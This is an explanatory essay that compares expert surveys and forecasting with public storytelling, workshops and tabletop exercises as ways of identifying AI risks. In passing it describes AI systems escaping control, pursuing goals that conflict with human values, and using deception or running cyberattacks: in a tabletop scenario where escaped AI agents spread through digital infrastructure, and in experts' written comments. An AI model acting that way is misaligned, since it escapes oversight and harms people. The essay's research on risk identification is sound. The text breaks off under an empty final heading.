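# Do participatory and design fiction methods surface different AI risks than expert elicitation?

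## What is being compared, and what counts as a different risk?

Risk identification means listing what could go wrong with a technology. Governments, companies and researchers identify the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in several ways. Some use expert elicitation, which collects judgments from specialists by a set procedure, such as a survey or a forecasting exercise. Others invite members of the public to write stories or meet in workshops, show people invented products, or put officials through a simulated crisis.

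Supporters of participatory and design fiction methods argue that experts overlook some risks. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, object that existing assessments of AI rely on domain experts and scientific viewpoints, and want ordinary people to think about impacts without first seeing an expert's framework. A sceptic would reply that the public mostly describes risks already on the experts' lists, in more vivid language. This disagreement is hard to settle without clear definitions of the methods and of "a different risk".

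### What happens in a session

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 computing papers that use stories about the future. It finds no common terminology and five different purposes, only one of which is anticipating threats. Researchers who want to learn what users need, or to give a marginalised group room to imagine technology on its own terms, may find few risks because of that aim, not because of who took part.

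A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran one with 272 specialists between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to work on AI governance and risk. They received definitions of 24 risks and, for each risk within their expertise, spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A month later they saw histograms of the panel's answers and the anonymous written reasons, and could change their numbers. A third round repeated the process. The study produced average probabilities for each risk and ratings of who is vulnerable to it and who should address it.

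In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for defined events, and the organisers score them where outcomes become known. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022 with 169 participants, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists in particular threats. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the sequence: people forecast alone, then debated in online groups of their own type, then joined a merged group of specialists and superforecasters, argued again and resubmitted. The product was a set of probabilities with reasons attached. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known answers, by the count in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right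 and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

In scenario writing, participants write a story instead of giving a number. Kieslich and colleagues gave 119 respondents in the European Union some information on what generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) can and cannot do. Each respondent then wrote a fictional scenario of about 300 words, set in their own society five years in the future, with a setting, characters and a plot that ended in some harm to the news environment. The researchers promised a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories, judged on creativity, specificity, believability and plausibility. They then identified recurring impacts in the stories, so the final list of risks depends partly on their interpretation.

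A citizen workshop is a facilitated meeting in which members of the public discuss or build possible futures. Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025), in *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, held workshops lasting either six or three and a half hours with 30 lay people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. Participants learned the basics of generative AI and then worked in groups on education, public services or arts and culture. They traced the consequences of using the technology, assessed the risks, mapped who had a stake and proposed measures. The organisers had asked what a desirable future would look like, so participants discussed risks as part of answering that question.

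Design fiction presents an invented technology as an ordinary thing inside a story or a made-up artefact, such as the instruction leaflet for a toy that doesn't exist. It is a form of speculative design, which uses objects or images of possible technologies to provoke discussion. For *Business (mis)Use Cases of Generative AI* (2020), researchers sketched uses and misuses of generative AI in 2030 and discussed them with informants, who also discussed future scenarios of their own. The same informants sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the researchers' scenarios and their own. People need no special training to make design fiction. *Dancing with the Unexpected and Beyond* (2022) reports workshops in which 130 Chinese students who were not designers wrote fictions with help from an AI system.

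A tabletop exercise is a facilitated role-play in which participants act as decision-makers in a simulated crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the most senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. They learn of a massive cyberattack that the government cannot attribute to anyone, and they debate what to tell the President. An update set one week later attributes the attack to AI agents that have escaped control and are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. The players debate again while notetakers record the discussion. The exercise produces lists of disputed issues, capabilities the players wished they had, and response plans that should be written, but the threat itself is scripted in advance.

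### Who takes part, and what they do

Each of these sessions combines a kind of participant with a kind of task, and either can change without the other. For example, specialists and lay people can do another exercise, the Futures Wheel, equally well. In this brainstorming method, which needs only pen and paper, people ask "what happens next?" about a technology, then about each consequence, usually for three rounds.

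| Task | Specialists or officials | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a fixed list of risks over several rounds (Delphi study) | AI risk specialists | None, by definition |
| Give probabilities for defined events (forecasting tournament) | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| Write a story about a future harm (scenario writing) | Technology developers, content creators | News consumers |
| Discuss and build futures in a group (workshop) | Researchers, officials, industry experts | Lay people in Nigeria, Japan and Germany |
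| Invent or discuss a fictional technology (design fiction) | Researchers | Students who were not designers |
| Play decision-makers in a crisis (tabletop exercise) | Officials, analysts, subject experts | Hardly anyone |
| Trace consequences in rounds (Futures Wheel) | Domain experts | Lay people |

Along a row only the participants change, and down a column only the task does. Most comparisons of expert and public views of AI risk change both, because specialists rated a list while lay people told stories. If the results differ, the comparison cannot show whether the people or the task was responsible. The starting material can also vary. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), similar teams did the same Futures Wheel from different lists of risks.

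Tabletop exercises use role-play and fiction, as citizen workshops do, but most of the players in those that deal with AI are experts and officials. Smith and colleagues chose players for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) drew 119 participants from senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts for *Infinite Potential*, a report in the same series on an AI-generated virus. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) put fifteen to twenty senior officials in each room in Germany, the Netherlands and France for *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. The *AGI × Animals Wargame* of September 2025 is an exception, because its 19 players were leaders of the animal movement, but they too took part as influential people in their own field. Tabletop exercises therefore differ from Delphi studies mainly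 in the task rather than the participants, and their results are poor evidence about what the public would add.

### The parts of a threat model

Lists of risks usually consist of categories, such as fraud or loss of control. Each category contains many threat models. A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, the steps and capability involved, and who is harmed.

Other definitions are narrower. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows cybersecurity practice and, for misuse, includes the attackers, their motives and what an AI system would let them do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term "risk modeling" instead, because "threat modeling" implies an attacker and some AI risks have none. Its models trace how a hazard, often a capability of the AI system, leads to an event and then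 to a consequence. Many of the harms lay people describe also lack an attacker, so a comparison across methods needs the broader definition, in which the cause can be a design flaw or a commercial incentive.

The pathway, or chain of steps leading to a harm, usually takes the most work to specify. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) starts with a system's capability, knowledge or affordance, identifies the hazard that arises directly from it, and follows the intermediate states to the final harm, noting where the risk spreads or grows. A sentence in a survey or a line on a workshop poster rarely gives that much detail. Anyone comparing methods therefore has to reconstruct part of the pathway, and two careful readers may reconstruct it differently.

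### Five levels of difference

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of a soft toy with built-in AI that answers children's questions about science. A child tells the toy, and nobody else, that someone is hurting them, and the school and the police may never hear of it. A senior specialist raised this case, not a lay participant. If a list of risks from AI toys already existed and a second group using another method raised this case, how much the group added would depend on what was already on the list.

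1. A new category. The old list covers wrong answers, bias and data collection. It has no heading for child protection, and the case opens one.
2. A new pathway inside a known category. The old list has a heading for overreliance on AI, and its compilers had in mind children who stop thinking for themselves. The abuse case fits the heading but runs by other steps: the child confides in the toy instead of a teacher, the toy passes nothing on, and the abuse continues.
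3. A newly named group of victims. The old list already records that adults in danger confide in chatbots and that no person finds out. The second group names children.
4. A different ranking or probability. Both groups have the case, but one puts it near the top and the other near the bottom.
5. The same content in different words. One group writes "disclosures of abuse to AI toys do not reach child protection services". The other tells of a girl who told her bear, and nobody came.

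One practical test is to imagine a manufacturer that has guarded against every risk on the old list, and ask what it would still miss. A new category or a new pathway would leave a gap, so both expand the set of threat models. For example, if a child tells a toy about abuse, a filter for wrong answers or a limit on playing time doesn't help. The toy needs some way to reach a responsible adult. A new ranking only changes the priority of safeguards already on the list, and new wording only changes whose experience is emphasized and who seems to be at fault. Either can matter a great deal in practice, because people may not read about a risk far down a table, but neither adds a threat model.

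It is disputed whether naming a new victim makes a known threat a different risk. Engineers tend to treat the victim as one variable among several. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds scenarios from an actor, a target and a means of attack, and its short example lists yield 560 combinations. Nobody would count each one as a newly discovered risk, and the method goes on to select representative ones. Human-centred security research starts with the people at risk. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) describes threats as dependent on people's situations rather than standardised, and treats participants as the experts on their own risks. *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026) applies a related approach to young Chinese women who live alone. Participants in this kind of work, who are often overlooked by mainstream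 cybersecurity research, name the threats they perceive and the protections they have or want. On this view, the victim's circumstances are much of the threat, so a catalogue entry without them is incomplete.

Both positions have a point, and a workable compromise is to ask whether changing the victim changes any other part of the model. With the toy, it does. An adult who confides in a chatbot can use a helpline number, but a six-year-old probably cannot. Alerting the account holder is not a sensible alternative if the account holder is the abuser. Because both the steps and the remedy differ, "children" here amounts to a new pathway. Replacing six-year-olds with seven-year-olds would change no other part of the model. The test needs a fairly detailed description of the harm, which many studies do not supply.

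When risk categories are broad, two panels can agree on a category while thinking of different threat models, and a workshop can appear to find a new risk when it has only described part of a category in more detail. Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts may have pictured different causal pathways for the same risk, and that "weapons & cyberattacks" covers both state weapons programmes and lone actors with off-the-shelf tools. The toy case is similarly hard to classify. It does not appear among the 27 toy risks that Fröhling and colleagues list from their AI agents, but one of those is "Child developmental monitoring becomes ineffective at scale". A reader who interprets that risk broadly could count the toy case as a new pathway to it, while a stricter reader would count it as a new category.

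### Listing risks and rating them

Identifying a risk means noticing that it could happen, while rating it means judging how likely or how bad it is. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adds a stage between them, modelling step by step how an identified risk would lead to harm, and uses the result to estimate probabilities.

The methods differ greatly in how much they ask participants to identify risks and how much to rate them. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from an existing taxonomy, so their panel rated risks but did not identify them. Tournament forecasters are in much the same position. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains that experts write the questions beforehand to be unambiguous and measurable, which leaves out much of the messiness of real situations. Futures Wheel participants do both tasks. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming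 for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), they list impacts "without judgement" through all three rounds, and only then mark each one as positive, negative or neutral. Scenario writers also identify risks, but their instructions ask for a plausible story, which is a much weaker requirement than a probable one.

Identifying risks and rating them require different things. One person who knows something unusual is enough to identify a risk, and a silly suggestion does little harm because somebody can strike it out later. Varied participants and freedom to digress both help. Good ratings are calibrated, meaning that events given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten, and they improve when organisers average many people's estimates. Averaging does not help find the unusual risk that only one participant thought of.

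Skill at rating is also rare, even among people chosen for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an exercise from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Those forecasts could be checked because the questions were short-range and had clear answers. Nobody can yet check a Delphi panel's probability of catastrophe by 2030 in that way, and a 300-word story doesn't give a probability at all.

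If the members of a specialist panel had only rated someone else's list, their failure to mention the case of the abused child would therefore mean little. The case's appearance in a story or an interview also wouldn't show that it is common.

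## What do expert methods find, and what do they leave out?

The specialists in the 2026 Delphi study rated a list of AI risks that the researchers supplied. Most earlier surveys had asked about the danger from AI as a whole, and few had compared one AI risk with another, so the study filled a gap. But its results depend heavily on that list and the rating scale, and the participants' written comments contain ideas that fit neither.

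### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues found participants through a database of conference attendees and authors, nominations by colleagues, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. They could track replies only to direct invitations and nominations. Through those routes, 163 of 826 invited experts (20 per cent) completed the survey. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79 per cent of the members who gave a region came from North America or Europe, and two came from Africa. University staff were the largest group. Nine participants worked for frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models.

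Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. Participants rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for AI's lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm.

The Delphi procedure is designed to let experts learn from each other's reasoning, and reading other people's reasons did change some minds. One participant had rated schools as minimally vulnerable to risks from AI agents that interact with one another. After reading the other experts' comments, this person accepted their point that tutoring and content-writing agents could spread errors and biases across course materials, and changed the rating to "highly vulnerable."

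MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* reproduces the question participants answered about every risk: how likely is each level of harm from this risk over the next five years? They answered it for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as now and add no AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the second description short to avoid anchoring participants on a particular figure, and they acknowledge that participants may have imagined quite different policies.

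The severity scale had five levels and ten areas of harm. Three of the areas looked like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss (US dollars) | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under 10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | 10,000 to 1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | 1 million to 100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
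| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | 100 million to 10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | 100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion arose during testing. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that each year, so the researchers raised the threshold without changing the level below it.

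### What the panel found

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. The highest average was 21.5 per cent, for "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether through misuse or accident. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21 per cent, and the concentration of power in a few hands at 18 per cent.

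Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, meaning an AI race that leads to unsafe releases, fell from about 17 per cent to 7 per cent. With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe was still at least 5 per cent for all 24 risks and above 10 per cent for five of them: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

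Participants also rated AI users and the people affected by AI decisions as the most vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages are averages of personal beliefs, not frequencies checked against events. An average can also hide disagreement. If four experts say 5 per cent and a fifth says 80, the mean is 20 per cent, which none of them believes. When rating severity, the panel disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes.

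Readers also can't simply combine the probabilities of the 18 risks, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks". If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would be 85 per cent, but the panel never made that estimate.

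The estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. One participant doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years that adds up to $100 billion, which meets the financial threshold without any single disastrous event. The researchers doubt that the anchors are equivalent across areas, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. Because the thresholds differ so much, it is hard to judge how much disagreement would remain under a shared definition.

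The choice of participants may also have raised the figures. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each participant rated only the risks they specialised in. In another question, all 272 participants chose up to three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that the severity scale may have missed part of what worries people about overreliance, or that risks outside a person's own field stand out more. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the question and the group of raters both changed.

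The written comments are closer to threat models than the scores are. Under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", one participant imagined a system with access to laboratory experiments that creates a lethal virus while trying to solve a human problem. Another expected agents to carry out long, sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A third thought a single superintelligence less likely than many narrow systems, each maximising something like profit or user engagement and doing damage on a smaller scale. Controls on laboratory equipment would stop only the first of these pathways, but the study has one average score for all three.

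One participant gave an equally specific example of unequal performance across groups. Some formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it in certain patients, who therefore don't receive transplants and are more likely to die waiting. The participant asked whether to count all those deaths as harm or to compare them with what would happen without the formula, which the severity scale didn't specify.

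The study's supplement prints three to five comments for each risk, chosen partly for reflecting a pattern across several experts. This is sensible for summarising a panel, but it makes an unusual pathway that only one expert thought of less likely to appear. Anyone looking for new threat models would do better to start with the full data, which is public, than with the published averages.

### Where the 24 risks came from

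The Delphi study's list of risks comes from the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that other people have already classified. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for frameworks, meaning documents that sort AI risks into categories. They retrieved 17,288 records, of which 43 documents qualified. Experts' recommendations added 31 more by December 2025, for a total of 74. The team extracted 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk and revised an existing taxonomy until it could hold them all. The final version has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains, which are the risks in the Delphi study. When Saeri and colleagues designed that study, the synthesis still drew on 43 frameworks.

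Combining frameworks gives a panel a longer list of risks to start from than any single framework would. On average, a framework covered only eight of the 24 subdomains, and even the broadest covered 20. The synthesis can also preserve concerns that appear in few frameworks. The welfare of AI systems appears in only 3 per cent of them and risks from interacting AI agents in 7 per cent, yet each has its own subdomain.

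But a risk could enter the database only if a suitable document already included it. The team excluded work in languages other than English, commentaries, theses, and anything about a single sector, location or category of risk. A detailed list of risks from AI toys would not have qualified, even if it included the child who tells a toy about abuse. Slattery and colleagues recommend specialised taxonomies to people who work in a narrow field, but a Delphi panel that uses only the general taxonomy won't see the risks that only the specialised ones list. The database also lacks harms that people have experienced but nobody has classified.

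Sorting 1,725 entries into 24 groups also removes detail. The abused child would probably come under "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers emotional dependence on AI, misplaced trust, and inappropriate use in medical emergencies. An expert could give that group a high or low score without thinking of children. The team could not place about 13 per cent of the entries, which had too little detail or did not fit its definition of a risk. It also has not tested whether outside readers would sort new risks into the same groups.

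A second synthesis gives some idea of how much the choice of documents matters. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) follows the European Union's AI Act in defining systemic risks as large-scale threats to whole societies or economies. It identifies 13 categories of these risks, based on a first, rapid reading of 86 documents selected from 1,781. One is harm to non-humans, which includes large-scale harm to animals and the creation of AI capable of suffering. The repository's 24 subdomains include AI welfare but have no heading for animals. Another category covers lasting changes to social structures, cultural norms and human relationships, which the repository divides among headings such as loss of human agency and the devaluation of human effort.

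Animals therefore became a separate category without public input. Researchers found this category in academic writing by using different search terms and a different definition of risk. If a citizen workshop had raised harm to animals and its organisers had checked the result only against the repository, they might have credited participants with a discovery that experts had already published.

### A risk that did not fit the scale

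The Delphi list included AI welfare, and 48 participants claimed expertise in it, but none of the ten areas of harm they had to rate allowed for an AI system as the victim. The instructions were to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it "where appropriate", which participants found difficult. The questions about vulnerability also had no option for AI systems, because the seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors were all human institutions or roles.

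Participants rated different harms. One thought it more than 99.999 per cent likely that the risk amounted to nothing, but added that AI systems capable of suffering might suffer far more than all factory farming has caused. Another thought current systems were very probably incapable of having welfare, and worried mainly that people who wrongly believe otherwise would make harmful decisions. The victims are AI systems in the first case and humans in the second, so an average of the two ratings has no clear meaning.

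Saeri and colleagues recognised this, so they left AI welfare out of the main figures, put its ratings in the supplement, and cautioned readers not to take the low scores as a judgment that the risk is unimportant. They also say the study probably undercounts risks to animals. But the headline total of 24 still includes AI welfare, so a reader who sees only the summary would assume the panel had assessed it like the rest.

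Changing the participants wouldn't have solved this problem, because animal advocates, philosophers or members of the public would have faced the same ten columns. They could have objected in the comments, as the experts did, but turning their objections into a severity rating would have required a different scale.

One expert made a similar objection about human victims. This participant wanted another category for people on the receiving end of AI-based services, such as loan or job applicants rejected because of a biased system. The form's "affected stakeholder" category arguably includes them already, but it also includes everyone else whom AI affects indirectly.

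### Forecasters answer questions, too

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Forecasters could describe unexpected pathways to harm in their written reasons, but the organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, collected forecasts on questions it had written and did not separately list the risks that participants proposed.

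The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, works in much the same way over a longer period. It gathers monthly forecasts for three years from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts and the public answer some of the same questions, so the institute can compare their ratings, but it can't tell from them which questions either group would have written.

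In one round, the threat model came before the forecast. Some experts believe that AI will speed up the development of better AI until its abilities grow explosively. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set of questions that the institute designed around that mechanism. The answers can show how plausible panellists find the mechanism and which early signs they expect, but not whether they would have thought of it on their own or had a different mechanism in mind that deserved its own questions.

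The panel also has a different purpose from a risk inventory. Open Philanthropy recommended a $1,071,000 grant for the panel and described its subject as AI capabilities, adoption, economic impacts and other topics. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a recent round in which participants were asked about AI's effect on society by 2040 and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Both topics bear on risk, but participants were not asked in either question what could go wrong.

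The panellists' written reasons again cover more topics than the questions do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of them to identify the mechanisms behind forecasts of fast or slow progress. A similar analysis could look for harms that several panellists mention but no question covers. However, it would find only harms that panellists thought of while answering questions about other topics.

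### When researchers ask experts an open question

Open questions in expert surveys don't always let participants add risks. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts about four risks and 27 safeguards, all chosen in advance. The open questions let participants suggest more safeguards, but the list of risks was fixed.

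Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a much larger survey, in which a team at University College London directly asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Few named an existential threat, despite its prominence in headlines and in warnings from well-known computer scientists.

A 2023 survey used a closed question, asking AI researchers to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A headline based on these answers would suggest that extinction is a serious concern among researchers, but answers to the open question suggest that it is rarely their main one.

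Both results can be true, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The samples also differed, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the wording. Still, it shows why answers to a closed question are poor evidence of what experts would raise unprompted.

An open question that asks for one main worry favours whatever is most prominent in a person's mind, so thousands of answers may converge on a few familiar subjects. Someone who knows of an obscure failure in medical software may still answer "misinformation". To find the obscure failure, researchers would have to ask for many risks, give people time, and follow up on how each harm would happen. The exercise in which a specialist raised the case of the abused child was closer to this approach.

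### Expert bias and expert knowledge

The other common explanation for gaps in expert lists is bias. *Expert biases in technology foresight* (Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni, 2020) reviews research on cognitive biases and identifies where they could distort an expert exercise about future technology. These biases include anchoring (staying too close to a starting figure or idea), desirability bias (judging something more likely because one wants it) and the false consensus effect (overestimating how many others think as one does).

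These biases could hide a risk. A developer who assumes that other people use a product much as developers do may never imagine a six-year-old confiding in it. A panel that receives 24 headings may stay close to them even when it can add comments. But Bonaccorsi and colleagues reviewed the literature and gave examples; they did not run an experiment comparing experts with lay people. Most of these biases affect people in general, so the review gives little reason to expect that replacing the experts would remove them.

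More direct evidence comes from the medical device industry. *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight* (dell'Orletta, 2019) compares the results of an expert exercise with the technology's actual performance five years later. The experts had expected some developments that did not occur and missed others that did. The study attributes these errors to bias, particularly the experts' difficulty in reasoning about functions. Reasoning about the function of a glucose meter, for example, would mean starting from the need to know a patient's blood sugar and considering every way to meet it, instead of picturing an improved version of today's meter.

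That explanation is plausible, and it suggests keeping the experts but giving them a different task. However, the exercise concerned technical performance, so experts who missed a device would not necessarily miss a harm. It also had no lay panel for comparison, so nobody knows whether non-experts would have missed the same developments.

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over generalist forecasters because distinguishing among 24 technical risks takes knowledge that generalists lack. The comment about kidney function supports that choice, because making it required knowing how the formula fails, in which patients, and how doctors use the result. A patient could describe waiting years for a transplant without learning that an estimate of kidney function had contributed to the delay.

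The 2022 tournament tested whether such knowledge improves forecasts. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated how well AI systems would do on three benchmarks, but the experts were less wrong. They had given the results AI actually achieved a probability of 21.4 per cent on MATH, 25 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 43.5 per cent on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The superforecasters had given 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. However, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well across all 38 resolved questions.

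Explicit probabilities also make disagreement easier to examine. Murphy and colleagues used them to separate each expert's own uncertainty from the differences between experts, which cannot be done with stories that lack probabilities. The two sources each accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts.

Other people can also check a forecast against events if the question is specific. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematical problems. Mathematicians can tell whether such a proof has appeared.

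Numerical estimates still need careful wording. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to revise its first report on the LEAP panel after a reader pointed out an error involving a question that asked for a prediction of other people's judgments. The reader could find the error because both the question and the reported result were available to compare. The Delphi panel's estimates run to September 2030. Deaths and financial losses may be countable by then, but people will probably still disagree about whether AI caused a "global breakdown of truth and trust", which is also classed as a catastrophe on the panel's scale.

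## What harms do members of the public describe?

When researchers ask members of the public how AI could do harm, people write mostly about lost jobs and money, false information, physical injury, and users who stop thinking for themselves. Expert lists have a heading for nearly all of these, but the public's answers often explain how the harm would happen, step by step, which a heading leaves out. A few answers describe harms that don't fit the expert lists.

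### What people write on their own

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers from five ethnic groups and two age bands. The survey began by describing two imaginary products. "Tech-X" could hold a conversation, draw, and write text and code, much like the chatbots of the time. "Tech-X 10", set five to ten years later, would match or exceed experts' knowledge, follow any instruction, and connect to the internet and other devices.

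Participants listed tasks for each product and picked the one they thought AI would change most. All the later questions concerned that task. Participants described how the task could harm people, first if somebody misused the AI and then if the AI performed badly. They also said who would suffer most and rated the size of the impact. Half of them finished within about 25 minutes.

The researchers sorted the answers into themes, and one answer could fall under several:

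| Theme | Harm from misuse (% of answers) | Harm from poor performance (% of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Social and psychological effects | 35.3 | 26.4 |
| Economic impact | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| Safety and security | 21.7 | 7.8 |
| Physical effects | 16.9 | 29.8 |
| Quality and reliability of the AI | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| Less learning and human development | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| Distrust of institutions, legal problems | 12.2 | 9.2 |
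| Slower progress | 2.0 | 4.7 |

The same people answered both questions about the same task, so the differences between the columns come from the questions or their order. Manipulation appeared in 12.9 per cent of the answers about misuse but 1 per cent of those about poor performance. Physical injury appeared in 12.9 per cent of the misuse answers and 23.7 per cent of the poor-performance answers. A survey with only one of these questions would have given a noticeably different picture of what Americans fear from AI.

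Small differences in the table mean little. Three of the researchers coded about a quarter of the answers by hand, then used the language model GPT-4 to apply their codes to the rest. Agreement between GPT-4 and the researchers was moderate to substantial. Some severity ratings also come from very few people. Slower progress received the highest average rating for harm from misuse, 7.5 on an eight-point scale, but only about six participants mentioned it.

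Stories have to get from a beginning to an end, so they tend to include more of the steps that lead to a harm than short survey answers, which often only name it. Kieslich and colleagues collected 119 stories about generative AI and the news. In a common sequence, a news organisation cuts costs or tries to publish faster, a journalist under pressure uses AI text without checking it, errors spread, and readers stop believing the news. Some characters know the AI text may be wrong and have to choose between doing their own research and keeping up with their colleagues. Declining media quality came up in nearly every story, and job losses, fake news and polarisation appeared in the stories of all three groups of writers.

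The instructions for that study required participants to describe a harm, but *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) let 106 Americans choose whether to write about desirable or undesirable effects of personal chatbots. Benefits to individuals appeared in 44 per cent of the stories and harms to individuals in 38 per cent. For society as a whole, 26 stories described a harm and only five a benefit. Many writers apparently expected chatbots to help the person using them, but few imagined that widespread use would benefit society.

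The individual harms in the chatbot stories included isolation, lost creativity, and job loss. Some characters were replaced by a chatbot, while others were fired for bad work after relying on one. For society, writers described unemployment and dependence on a few technology companies. Three other harms came from one writer each: a falling birth rate as people withdraw into conversations with chatbots, greater social division, and the abandonment of religion.

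The researchers value these rare answers because an impact that one writer mentions may matter greatly to a small part of the population. That is sensible in a study meant to identify risks, but we can't tell from 106 stories whether a rare answer reflects a particular group's experience or just one person's imagination. The study did find that 59 per cent of white writers described undesirable effects, compared with 44 per cent of other writers. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because the sample was small.

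### Harms that only one group named

The writers in the news study were 35 news consumers, 41 content creators and 43 technology developers. Only consumers wrote about mental harm and about people growing tired of the news. Only content creators worried that readers would no longer be able to tell journalism from advertising. Only developers described a loss of control over AI. Kieslich and colleagues attribute such differences to the writers' roles and conclude that impact assessments should include people with varied experience and expertise.

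This evidence may not show that the choice of participants matters, because each group also had a different task. The researchers told consumers to make their main character a news consumer, creators to write about a content creator, and developers to write about a developer. They added this rule after a trial in which people had trouble imagining characters unlike themselves. A developer who had to write about a news consumer might also have described someone exhausted by the news.

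A harm also counted as present in a group if a single story contained it, so one more story could have changed the result. For example, the study lists copyright as an impact that only news consumers described. But when the researchers later asked everyone what could reduce the harm in their stories, content creators called for copyright protection more than the other groups did. They evidently knew about the risk but hadn't happened to write about it. Similarly, the researchers associate security risks with developers, but their example, a radio station hacked by criminals with links to former journalists, comes from a news consumer.

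### Harm from AI that people don't get

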